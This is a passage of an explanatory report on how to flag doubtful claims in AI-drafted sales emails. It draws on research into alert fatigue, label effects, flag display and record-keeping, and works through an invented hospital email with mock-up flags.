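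When reviewers are short of time, flagging more claims can lead them to catch fewer errors. At three minutes a check, reviewing every flag takes six hours at the sensitive setting and an hour and 42 minutes at the strict one. A team with three hours would catch about 12 errors at the sensitive setting and all 15 flagged errors at the strict one. The team would need almost four hours to catch more at the sensitive setting.

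Reviewers who know the customers can handle more flags. The seller can dismiss the flag on the hospital's new records system (claim C) in a second. If she could dismiss half of the 97 false alarms that quickly, about a third of the remaining flags would mark real errors. A colleague covering her inbox would have to investigate every flag.

The share of correct flags also depends on the drafts. If a share $p$ of claims are false, and the checker flags a share $d$ of the false claims and a share $f$ of the true ones, then

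$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

At the sensitive setting, $d$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.1. If a better drafting model cut the share of false claims from 3% to 1%, the share of correct flags would fall from 20% to about 7% with the same checker. Real checkers may be less accurate than this invented one. With GauntletScore's average detection and false-alarm rates, only about 12% of the flags on the original 1,000 claims would be correct.

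### Do frequent false alarms make people respond less?

The largest record of people dismissing warnings comes from hospital prescribing software. When a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe for the patient, the software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. In the 23 studies that *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

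Many of those overrides were correct. In the review of 23 studies, assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. A doctor who rightly overrides an alert is like the seller who keeps claim C despite its flag. The override rate also doesn't show whether the doctor considered the alert first, so it can't be used to set the checking rates in the example.

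*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether clinicians respond less when they get more alerts. The researchers analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, including more than a million reminders about care such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per patient visit accepted 15.8% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 26.7%. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance.

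If each extra reminder caused a 30% drop, the total number accepted per visit would peak at three reminders and fall with the fourth. But this was an observational study, and clinicians who get more reminders may also have sicker patients. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no link between the number of alerts and the override rate. In their own data, clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more of the reminders, which isn't what simple overload would predict.

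They found no sign that people tire of an alert merely because it has been in use for a while. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference to acceptance either.

Studies of wearable monitors for hospital patients also report harm from frequent alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could signal a patient's decline, and some switched them off.

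Complaints about alerts are an unreliable measure of how well the alerts work. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, one participant described getting no useful alerts from the hospital's software: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". If a sales manager hears no complaints about flags, reviewers may have stopped reading them.

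Alarm researchers distinguish *compliance* (acting on an alarm) from *reliance* (assuming all is well when there is no alarm). Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people more often complied without checking when a larger share of alarms were correct. When the automation performed worse, they were more likely to look for other information to verify its output.

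In the example, reviewers who behaved like the people in those experiments might check a larger share of the sensitive flags than of the strict ones, and the sensitive setting would then work better. With the strict setting, they might delete flagged sentences without checking them, which would remove the errors but also some true claims. However, the participants could verify an alarm within the experiment, whereas a seller may have to wait two days for a colleague's reply. In Schuler's own work, participants accepted lower accuracy on the task that the automation helped with so that they could give more attention to another task. A seller with a full inbox may likewise check flags less carefully to keep up with other messages.

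People may also keep depending on an aid after its reliability drops below about 75%, even if they would do better by ignoring it, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), which cites Wickens and Dixon among others. Overall reliability is a misleading measure when errors are rare, so that threshold isn't a target for claim checkers. In the example, a checker that never flagged anything would be right on 97% of the claims, compared with only 90% for the sensitive checker.

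The research makes it plausible that reviewers respond to a smaller share of flags when most are false alarms. It doesn't establish the example's assumption that the share they check would halve.

### Critics that find more problems also invent more

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of code review, measured the trade-off between finding real problems and reporting false ones. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to comment on mistakes in AI-written code. To get difficult test cases with known answers, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. They also used code in which an earlier reviewer had found a bug.

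The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include the real bug. Longer critiques also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. To control the length, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted quality} + \lambda \times \text{number of highlighted passages}$$

A second model, trained on contractors' ratings, predicted the quality of the critiques. A higher $\lambda$ favoured longer critiques, and the four values tested gave averages of two to five highlighted passages. Raising $\lambda$ made the critiques more complete but also added more false problems, and it didn't require retraining the critic.

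McAleese and colleagues couldn't say which setting was best. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of human judgements for each setting and training a model on each, which was too expensive.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and their critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented ones. That is encouraging for human review, but the contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. A seller with a minute for each email can't filter flags as carefully.

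Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI accepted somewhat fewer detected bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms in the code reviewer it later released to customers. They made this choice because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments.

For comparison, the strict setting in the example assumes that reviewers check 80% of flags. OpenAI's figure instead counts comments that led to a change, and a programmer can check a comment, find it wrong and change nothing. OpenAI also published no matching figure for a noisier version of the tool. Its results show that people act on many comments from a selective reviewer, but not that the selective setting catches more bugs overall.

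### When unmarked text looks verified

A checker with a stricter threshold for flagging leaves more errors unmarked. That matters more if people assume that unmarked claims have been approved, which researchers call the *implied truth effect*. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, credit Pennycook and colleagues with finding this effect in misinformation labels. When some posts carry a label, people trust the unlabeled ones more because they assume those have passed a fact check.

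Höltervennhoff and colleagues looked for a similar side effect of labels on AI-generated images. They showed 24 news posts, each with an image, to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half the claims were true, and half the images were AI-generated. One group saw no labels. A second group saw the label "AI-Generated" on the AI-generated images, and a third saw the same labels but with some deliberately wrong or missing.

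Labels on AI images helped participants reject slightly more of the false claims those images illustrated (84.9%, compared with 82.1% without labels). But the groups with labels were more likely than the group without them to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

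Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured the extra belief in false claims with ordinary photographs, but the implied truth effect is only one possible explanation for it. They suggest that labels may instead have drawn people's attention to AI images and away from older forms of deception. They also mention a study of AI labels on headlines that found no such spillover. The labels in their own experiment showed how an image was made, not whether the claim was true, so a verification flag could have a larger or smaller effect.

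*Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) offers much weaker evidence. The study tested a browser extension that highlights faulty reasoning in online comments. One of the 18 participants worried that readers might think "just the highlight is the iffy part and everything else is accurate", but the study didn't measure whether this happened. Lim and colleagues suggest having people read the text before the highlights appear, though they haven't tested this.

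The translation study described earlier is closer to email review. In that study, highlights led the Dutch translators to change less of the unhighlighted text, though fewer edits don't necessarily mean more missed errors. The developers of SpanUQ and of OpenAI's code reviewer warn that users may treat unmarked work as checked, but neither group measured how often this happens.

To see what is at stake, suppose a reviewer normally finds a third of the errors in unmarked text, about the share that the physicians caught in the patient-message simulation. The example then gives these totals for the 30 false claims:

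| | Errors caught if she still reads unmarked text carefully | Errors caught if she checks only flags |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 10 | – |
| Sensitive setting | about 12 | about 10 |
| Strict setting | 17 | 12 |

Relying on the lack of a flag makes the reviewer miss five errors at the strict setting and two at the sensitive one. At the sensitive setting, the checker has almost no benefit. A company that uses strict flags therefore has more reason to make sure people still read the rest of the email.

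Reviewers might lose this habit if they learned about missed errors. In Schuler's pooled experiments, people checked more when the automation more often failed to give a needed alert. But the seller may never learn that the security certificate had lapsed (claim E).

### Searching further before flagging

A checker that can settle doubtful claims itself can remove false alarms without a stricter setting. Suppose a second search finds evidence for 60 of the 97 true claims that the sensitive setting flagged. The reviewer then has 61 flags, 24 of them on real errors. The share of correct flags rises to 39%, close to that of the strict setting, and the checker still flags nine more errors than it would at that setting.

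OpenAI's code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole project and run the code. When it could see only the lines a programmer had changed, it still found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a small amount of computing was enough to catch a large share of the known serious bugs, and that additional computing mainly reduced false alarms.

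Anthropic's legal team gave Claude a similar instruction. According to Todorova, the team reviews every blog post, web page and marketing email before publication, and dozens can arrive in the days before a product launch. Molly Villagra, a product counsel with no engineering background, set up a Slack channel where Claude reads each item first. Claude can search the company's Slack messages, an internal document index and the public web.

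After the newsletter review described earlier, Villagra had Claude add her request to its instructions, so that it would try to settle its own flags in future reviews. She later had Claude go through the lawyers' feedback each Friday and propose changes to the instructions for her approval.

Anthropic reports that review now takes 30 minutes per item instead of a day or longer. It doesn't report how many flags Claude raised before and after the new instruction, or whether more errors got through, so the case illustrates a sensible division of work but doesn't show that it is safe.

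Claude may remove a flag for a bad reason. If it flagged the claim about the security certificate and then found the outdated internal page, it would remove a correct flag. In the example, suppose the second search also wrongly cleared four of the 24 flagged false claims. The reviewer would still see flags on 20 errors, more than the strict setting provides, but the four cleared claims would look as safe as the rest of the email. Keeping the source with each cleared claim would let someone check a sample of them.

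### Ranking by harm

A checker can also put the most harmful possible errors first. Trębacz and colleagues propose showing a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. For an email claim with a probability $p$ of being false, the rule is:

$$pH - v - (1-p)f > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{v+f}{H+f}$$

Here $H$ is the harm from sending the error, $v$ is the effort of checking the claim, and $f$ is the extra burden of a false alarm, such as disruption.

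Suppose a check takes three minutes and a false alarm wastes another two. If a false promise of 24-hour support (claim B) would waste 600 minutes of the company's time, flagging the claim is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 0.8%. If naming the wrong month for the hospital's own project would waste only 10 minutes, the chance has to exceed 42%.

The strict setting leaves out 87 flags that the sensitive one includes, and nine of those (about 10%) mark real errors. By this rule, a flag with a 10% chance of being right is worth showing on the support promise but not on the project month, so no single setting suits both claims.

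But the rule treats each flag separately, and frequent flags may make people less likely to check any of them. A cut-off of 0.8% would flag nearly every important promise. It makes more sense to rank the flags by the rule, show as many as reviewers will check, and keep the rest in a list they can open. Graded labels could show that the claims in that list are still unverified.

Drug alerts show why severity alone is a poor basis for ranking. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) examined 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The software raised false alarms partly because it ignored details, such as heart test results, that help show whether the danger applies to a particular patient.

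Prescribers have accepted more selective alerts more often. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts from software that screened out many of the less important ones. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), prescribers accepted 1,479 (63%) of 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genetic tests showed that they break down certain drugs more slowly.

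These figures don't prove that better selection caused the higher acceptance, because the studies covered different drugs, clinics and years. Acceptance of the genetic alerts also varied from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care. Selection doesn't make every dismissal safe either. In the 2013 study, nearly a third of the sampled overrides by the doctors who overrode alerts most often were inappropriate.

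### Grouping repeated flags

In the records that Ancker and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the reminders a clinician received, and almost a third of the drug alerts, were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians with a high share of repeats accepted 17.0% of their reminders, compared with 25.4% for those with a low share. Ancker and colleagues suggest reducing repeats to reduce overrides, but they didn't test the change.

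An AI system that drafts many similar emails may produce repeats even faster. If it puts the invented 40% saving (claim D) into 50 emails, the checker can show one flag with a list of the affected drafts. A colleague in marketing can then settle the question once for every email with the same wording, so reviewers don't make 50 separate searches that all lead to that colleague.

A reviewer's answer about a claim doesn't always apply when the claim appears in another message. One customer's contract may include 24-hour support while the hospital's doesn't, so the checker has to group claims about support by contract as well as by wording. It should also reopen a settled claim when the source changes. Otherwise, emails could keep citing a certificate that has lapsed since a reviewer confirmed it last year.

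Grouping can also help within a single email. The false promise of 24-hour support and the assurance that the hospital's team "will have cover" depend on the same line of the price sheet. If one flag marks both passages, the seller has one fact to check and is less likely to correct the first passage but leave the second.

Counting flags by cause can reveal a problem that the company should fix at the source. In the study of very severe interactions, one combination of blood thinners accounted for 49.8% of alerts. If half of a sales team's flags come from one missing price sheet, adding it to the system's data would remove the false alarms among them without making the checker less sensitive.

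## How should a flag be shown, and what should it ask the reviewer to do?

A flag should show the reviewer the relevant lines of the source and offer choices that fit the checker's verdict. An experiment on checking AI answers supports showing the source. The hospital email shows why the choices should vary. The seller can confirm the new records system (claim C) from memory but needs a document to confirm the 40% saving (claim D).

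Much of the research on displaying flags measures only which displays people prefer. Preferences are weak evidence of what works, since most of the translators described earlier saw no benefit in highlights that helped them correct serious errors.

### Colours, numbers or words

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 104 employees of a multinational technology company rated several displays of the same AI answer about Beyoncé's films. The answer appeared next to a Wikipedia paragraph that contradicted about half of it. Participants saw the plain answer first, then versions with "factuality scores" from 0 (red) to 1 (green). The researchers had written the scores by hand, so the scores were always right.

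One of the three styles coloured every part of the answer, another coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5, and the third added a number and a coloured underline to every part. Participants saw each style applied to single words and to whole phrases, where one wrong word lowered the phrase's score. They rated their trust in the AI system and how easy it was to judge the answer's accuracy, both on a seven-point scale.

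| Display | Trust, phrases | Trust, words | Ease, phrases | Ease, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every part coloured | 3.31 | 3.62 | 4.74 | 4.72 |
| Only doubtful parts coloured | 3.22 | 3.49 | 4.53 | 4.88 |
| Numbers | 3.21 | 3.54 | 4.38 | 4.32 |

The plain answer scored 2.63 for trust and 4.29 for ease. Participants ranked the fully coloured version first whether words or phrases were marked. 53% preferred marks on phrases, and 27% preferred them on words. Do and colleagues therefore recommend colouring every phrase.

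The ratings give that recommendation little support. The six designs didn't differ significantly from each other in trust or ease. Nobody had to find or correct an error, so the study can't show which design helps people do so. Because the plain answer always came first, some of the improvement may also have come from rereading the same short text.

All six designs raised trust in a system whose answer was half wrong. People may reasonably trust a system more if it points out its own mistakes, but a company that wants careful review shouldn't choose a display because it raises trust.

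For an email, words have an advantage over colours and numbers. A score of 0.2 could mean that the price sheet contradicts the promise of 24-hour support (claim B) or that nobody has filed evidence for the 40% saving. These problems need different responses, and the labels "contradicted" and "not found" show the reviewer which one a claim has. Colour can still draw attention to the sentence, but it shouldn't be the only way to show the verdict, because some people can't distinguish red from green.

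### Marking every claim or only the doubtful ones

If only doubtful claims carry a mark, the reviewer can't tell whether the checker found support for the rest or never examined them. Colouring every claim removes that ambiguity, but green marks for supported claims carry the risk described earlier, because the claim about the lapsed security certificate (claim E) would get one.

A grey label with the name and date of the source might avoid both problems. On claim E it could read "internal page, no expiry date shown". That shows the seller where the claim came from without declaring it true, and the missing date gives her a reason to check. Do and colleagues didn't test labels of this kind.

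The researchers tested two ways of linking an answer to its source, numbered references and highlights in the source paragraph. Both raised trust, to 3.40 and 3.23, but lowered the rating for ease of checking from 4.29 to 3.81. Participants said the links overwhelmed and distracted them. The lower rating may partly reflect the work of comparing two texts, which people could skip when there were no links. In an email with five claims, grey labels should be small enough that the one or two real flags stand out.

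### In the text or in a list

Mei and colleagues measured how people used two displays. Their 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, each reviewed two AI-written texts on general-knowledge topics before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They could check only five statements in each text, for example by opening a Wikipedia page or asking another AI model.

One display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, the researchers' own system U-Lens, marked specific words, sentences or relationships in the text and listed them at the side, with the most doubtful first. Clicking a mark opened a card that gave the reason for the doubt and suggested a next step.

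| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Time from choosing how to check to saving the result | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Checks spent on statements without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in verdicts could be due to chance. U-Lens was better at directing people to errors than at helping them reach the right verdict. Nearly every statement its users chose to check contained an error, but more than a quarter of their verdicts were wrong.

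The experiment can't show how much the list contributed, because U-Lens also had finer marks, reasons and suggested actions. In interviews, 16 participants said they used the list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first. Six worried about losing their sense of the whole text or overlooking unmarked parts. One said of an unmarked sentence that contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence".

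In a short email, marks in the text are more useful than a list, because the seller can see all five sentences at once and has to edit the flagged one anyway. A ranked list works better for a long proposal, or for a morning's queue of drafts in which one email contains a false promise.

The U-Lens cards also show how much to write beside a mark. Eight participants found the explanations too long or repetitive, and one said the reason for flagging the statement mattered most. Participants followed the main suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks, but ten said the system helped them work out what to ask or look for. A flag on the 40% saving could likewise include a ready-made question for the marketing team.

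### Source passages or an AI's explanation

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information. They had 162 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform, check AI answers about three popular science articles on threatened animals. The answers covered five points from each article, including where the study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had asked a model for plausible mistakes, such as Alberta, Canada, for a study done in Scotland.

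Each participant judged 15 answers with one kind of support:

- **Whole article:** a PDF that they could search and scroll through.
- **Passages:** the three paragraphs that a keyword search rated most relevant to the answer.
- **AI explanation:** a text about why the answer was right or wrong. Participants were told that a different AI had checked the answer.

| Measure | Whole article | Passages | AI explanation |
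|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two estimated rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. If $a$ is the share of correct judgements and $r$ the share of answers accepted, then

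$$\text{share of wrong answers caught} = 0.5 + \frac{a-r}{0.6}.$$

Irons and colleagues found that participants were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers with AI explanations than with either alternative. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but most answers were correct, so people could accept almost everything and still score about 80%. Participants with AI explanations were as confident in their judgements as the others, so they didn't realise they were missing more errors.

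The explanations were biased towards acceptance because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Sometimes the model objected to a wrong answer instead, and the researchers kept those objections. The result is a reason for caution about explanations that defend a claim. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that present evidence without recommending a verdict, or that argue both sides. They cite earlier work in which arguing both sides showed promise, though it may not eliminate over-reliance.

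Passages also had a drawback. By the estimate above, people rejected 16% of the correct answers when shown passages, compared with 9% when shown the whole article. Irons and colleagues speculate that people leaned towards rejection when the passages were inconclusive. The same could happen with claim C, where the search finds old emails about the hospital's records system but nothing about a change in May. The flag needs a note that those emails don't contradict the claim.

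If half of 100 flagged claims were false and these rates carried over, reviewers given passages would catch about 40 of the 50 false claims and wrongly reject about eight true ones. Reviewers given AI explanations would catch about 20 and wrongly reject one. Passages are the better choice when a false claim would do much more harm than a missing sentence.

Excerpts may be too short to check some claims. For answers that listed or summarised several points, people given the whole article were more accurate than people given AI explanations. They were also more accurate than people given passages, but that difference could be due to chance. A flag should therefore link the quoted lines to the full document. One line of the price sheet is enough to cast doubt on a claim of 24-hour support, but the seller may need the hospital's contract to rule out a special deal.

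The experiment doesn't show whether people would open the sources without being told to. The researchers left out articles for which a participant hadn't opened enough of the supporting information. They also gave everyone material from the right article, whereas a company's checker may retrieve the wrong document. The participants weren't professionals, and no customer depended on their answers.

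These results favour putting the decisive line of the source beside the claim, where the seller can read it without clicking. The flag should also name the document, give its date and state in one sentence what the checker found. It shouldn't include a paragraph arguing for the claim.

An explanation that argues against the claim could mislead in the other direction. In the U-Lens study, nine participants said the explanations changed or increased their suspicion of a statement, which helped because almost all the statements they checked contained errors. Claim C is true, so a similar argument against it would encourage the seller to delete a true sentence. Suggested rewording carries a similar risk because it recommends a decision before she has looked at the evidence.

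### Before, during or after reading

A flag can appear before, while or after the reviewer reads the draft. Showing flags first saves time, but she may go straight to the marked sentences. If they appear afterwards, she has a reason to read the whole draft, although she may click straight through to them if she is in a hurry.

In a stricter version, the reviewer commits to a judgement before she sees the checker's verdict. For example, the seller might have to say how she knows about the change in May. She would answer "the buyer told me at lunch", and a later "not found" from the checker would be less likely to make her doubt the claim. If she had to say how she knows about the 40% saving, she would notice that she has no answer.

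Do and colleagues' study comes close to this arrangement, because participants rated the plain answer's accuracy before seeing any marks. Seventeen of the 104 participants rated the answer, which was half wrong, at least 5 out of 7. Their trust fell once they saw the marks, while trust rose among the other 87. The marks may have corrected the first ratings, but people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to move towards the middle on a second one anyway. No group saw the marks first, so the study can't show whether the order helped.

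Committing first also takes time. If a team reviewed 200 emails with five claims each and spent ten seconds on each claim, it would need about two hours and 47 minutes for this step alone. Asking only about flagged claims would be faster, but reviewers would then know which claims the checker had flagged. The team could instead save time by asking only about prices, deadlines and performance figures, flagged or not. Neither Irons and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues varied the order, so a company should try committing first on part of its queue before requiring it everywhere.

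### Should a flag block the send button?

A reviewer can send a message without responding to an optional flag, but a blocking flag holds the message until she responds. She can still respond without checking the claim, as doctors may when they override drug alerts.

Approving a flagged claim should not be much easier than correcting it. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people who had to type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure accepted more wrong figures. An email tool would create the same incentive to approve if "approve" took one click and "correct" meant opening the price sheet and rewriting a sentence. Asking the seller for a source when they keep a flagged claim would reduce that incentive.

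Anthropic's *launch-review*, a set of instructions for checking a product before its release, requires an extra step before approval. Before Claude tells a non-lawyer that a launch is clear, or clear with conditions, it has to ask whether they have reviewed it with an attorney. If they haven't, Claude prepares a one-page brief for them to take to one. Claude doesn't have to ask before saying that a launch is blocked or needs escalation. The instructions include no results showing whether people answer the question honestly.

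In the hospital email, it makes sense to block sending over the support promise, because a source contradicts it and the customer may rely on it, and over the 40% figure, which needs evidence before it goes out. The flag on the May change can be optional, since the buyer would quickly correct a wrong month. If every "not found" flag blocked sending, the seller would soon learn to clear flags without checking the claims.

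### Risk levels and graded labels at Anthropic

Anthropic's self-review tool for marketing rates each problem as low, medium or high risk. According to Anthropic, the text then goes to the right lawyer with the problems already marked.

A risk level helps a marketer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't show what is wrong. The support promise and the 40% figure could both be high risk, although the first needs correcting and the second needs evidence. Anthropic's account also doesn't define the three levels, so "high" might mean that a statement is probably false or that it would do serious harm if it were false.

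A claim-by-claim format separates these questions better. Anthropic's *claude-for-legal*, a public collection of instructions for legal work, describes every output as a draft for a lawyer to review. According to the copy of its marketing-claims file on skills.sh's *marketing-claims-review* page, Claude extracts every claim and classifies it as puffery (vague praise), factual, comparative, implied or absolute. It then checks the evidence and suggests a fix for every claim except puffery.

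An independent adaptation, Agnostic Skills for Legal's *Marketing Claims Review*, shows what such a format can look like. Its entry for the 40% saving might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Similar customers have cut their review time by 40%" |
| Type | Specific factual |
| Substantiation on file | No |
| Call | Needs substantiation |
| Suggested fix | Remove the sentence unless marketing has a study |
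| Why | No source gives this figure |

The adaptation also has the AI work out what evidence the specific claim requires, such as who measured the result, when, and with how large a sample. The AI ends by listing the missing evidence and who should supply it, which would direct the seller to a colleague in marketing. But "No" under substantiation could mean either that a claim has no source or that a source contradicts it, and an email checker needs to distinguish the two.

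The launch-review instructions also grade how urgently a reader should check a legal citation. They use three labels for citations that Claude supplies from memory:

- **settled:** well-known laws that are unlikely to have changed
- **verify:** details such as thresholds, effective dates and enforcement actions
- **verify-pinpoint:** exact subsections, pages or paragraphs, which carry the highest risk of fabrication

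According to the instructions, the labels are graded because "a reader who verifies everything verifies nothing". Citations from a research tool keep the tool's name, and those from the user are labelled "user provided". *marketing-claims-review* (2026), an outside audit by Gen Agent Trust Hub, reports that the marketing file also uses the graded labels.

A similar scheme could work for emails. If the checker could read the seller's instruction, the label "User provided" would suit the May change, because a colleague would then know whom to ask. A precise figure such as 40% would get the most urgent label, as an exact page number does.

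The grades are based on the type of citation, so they don't measure how likely a particular citation is to be wrong. They also require a working search. According to *Product Counsel Plugin*, a description of the product-law part of the collection, every citation is labeled "verify" if no research tool is connected, so the labels no longer distinguish between citations as the grading was meant to do.

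Another rule in the launch-review instructions would improve "not found" flags. When a legal search returns little, Claude must report the number of results and stop, rather than fill the gap from memory. It then offers to broaden the search, try another tool, search the web, or leave the point unverified. This lets the reader see how thorough the search was and decide whether to continue it.

### Flags for claims B, C and D

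These invented flags apply the same ideas to the hospital email. The seller would see each one beside the sentence it concerns.

**Claim B**

> "Your plan includes 24-hour support, so your team will have cover"
>
> **Contradicted.** The current price sheet lists support for this plan as "Mon–Fri, 9–5".
>
> **Searched:** price sheet, customer record, emails with the hospital. None mentions special support terms.
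>
> **Choose one:**
> - Correct the support hours and the sentence about cover
> - Keep the claim and attach the hospital's special terms
> - Ask the contracts team
> - Remove both statements

**Claim C**

> "when you change your records system in May"
>
> **Not found.** No source confirms this or conflicts with it.
>
> **Searched:** customer record, emails with the hospital. Two emails mention the records system, but neither mentions a change.
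>
> **Not searched:** your drafting instruction, phone calls, meetings.
>
> **Choose one:**
> - I know this (who told you, and when?)
> - Add a source
> - Correct the month
> - Turn it into a question
> - Ask a colleague who works with the hospital
> - Remove it

**Claim D**

> "Similar customers have cut their review time by 40%"
>
> **Not found.** This figure needs evidence on file before the email goes out.
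>
> **Searched:** brochures, customer case studies, product documents. One brochure mentions faster reviews but gives no figure.
>
> **Choose one:**
> - Attach the evidence (who measured it, when, and for how many customers?)
> - Change the figure to match the evidence
> - Ask marketing: "Do we have a study behind the 40% figure?"
> - Remove it

The choices differ because the same action can be right for one claim and wrong for another.

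| Action | B: 24-hour support | C: new records system | D: 40% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm with a source | Only with written special terms | Yes, for example with a project plan | Yes, with a study |
| Confirm from own knowledge | No, the written terms decide | Yes | No, the company needs evidence on file |
| Correct | Yes, to business hours | Yes, if the date has moved | Yes, if a study gives another figure |
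| Soften | No, "I believe" leaves the promise false | Yes, as a question | No, "many customers save time" still needs evidence |
| Remove | Yes, if support needn't come up | Only if nobody can confirm it | Yes, if no evidence arrives in time |
| Ask a colleague | Contracts team | Someone who knows the hospital | Marketing |

Softening is the easiest action to misuse. A seller who changes "40%" to "significantly" removes the detail that looked suspicious, and a checker may no longer flag the sentence, even though the company still has no evidence that its customers saved any time.

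The flag on C includes a "not searched" line because the seller needs to know where the checker couldn't look. Without it, "not found" sounds like the result of a complete search. But seeing the line, she may dismiss every flag as a gap in the data, so the flag also includes a question about who told her the claim and when.

The quoted price-sheet line in B has the best support, from Irons and colleagues' comparison of passages with explanations, though the participants were judging answers about news articles. The wording of the three flags, the "not searched" line and the different choices are untested. A company could test them by planting false claims in practice drafts, along with true claims that the reviewers know about but the checker can't confirm. It would then count how many of the false claims the reviewers remove and how many of the true ones they keep.

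### What a single "approve" button leaves out

With only an "approve" button, the seller would click it for very different reasons. She might approve the May change because she heard the news from the buyer, the 40% saving because the number sounded plausible, and the support promise because she had found a special contract or hadn't noticed the flag. A manager who looked at the approvals later couldn't tell a checked claim from an overlooked one, and neither could the checker the next time the claim came up.

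The button also doesn't let her partly agree. She may be sure that the hospital is changing its records system but unsure of the month. If she can only approve or reject the sentence, she has to either send the doubtful date or remove the correct fact along with it. She could edit the sentence by hand, but the software would have no record of whether she had corrected a fact or changed the style.

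If the button covers the whole email, she also appears to approve claims she never considered. The lapsed certificate isn't flagged, so her click would count as human confirmation of an outdated page. Labelling the button "send" wouldn't imply that she had checked those claims.

More choices take longer to read, which matters when a reviewer has a minute for each email. The flag could show the two most likely actions and put the others in a menu. For the support promise, the two actions shown would be "correct" and "attach special terms". For the May change, they would be "I know this" and "turn it into a question".

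Sellers might still choose "I know this" without checking the claim, as they might with "approve", if it were the quickest way to clear a flag. Asking for a name and a date makes this slightly harder, but a hurried seller can type anything. A manager could ask her about a few of these answers each month, while she still remembers the conversations.

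## What should be recorded when a reviewer confirms or corrects a claim?

The record should show what the reviewer decided, when, and on what grounds. A company can then use it to support the claim, correct the system's data, and measure whether reviewers check claims at all.

| Use | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|
| Evidence for the claim | The exact wording, the document behind it, and the date the company obtained that document |
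| Repair of the system's data | The fact, who vouched for it, how they knew, which customer it concerns, and when it expires |
| Measure of checking | The checker's verdict, the reviewer's choice, the sources she opened, and the result of any later audit |

The flags suggested for the hospital email would collect many of these details.

### Evidence that even a true claim needs

Advertising rules in the UK and the United States require companies to hold evidence for certain claims before making them. A true claim can therefore break the rules if the company finds the proof only afterwards.

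In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) administers an advertising code that requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before they distribute a message (rule 3.7). The rule applies to claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective and that evidence can prove. The ASA may treat a claim as misleading if it lacks adequate evidence.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive advertising. Its policy statement on substantiation (FTC, 1984) requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for objective claims about a product or service before publishing them. Proof found later doesn't remove a company's liability, but the FTC says that bringing a case is often inappropriate when that proof shows the claim was true.

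| | UK advertising code | US substantiation policy |
|---|---|---|
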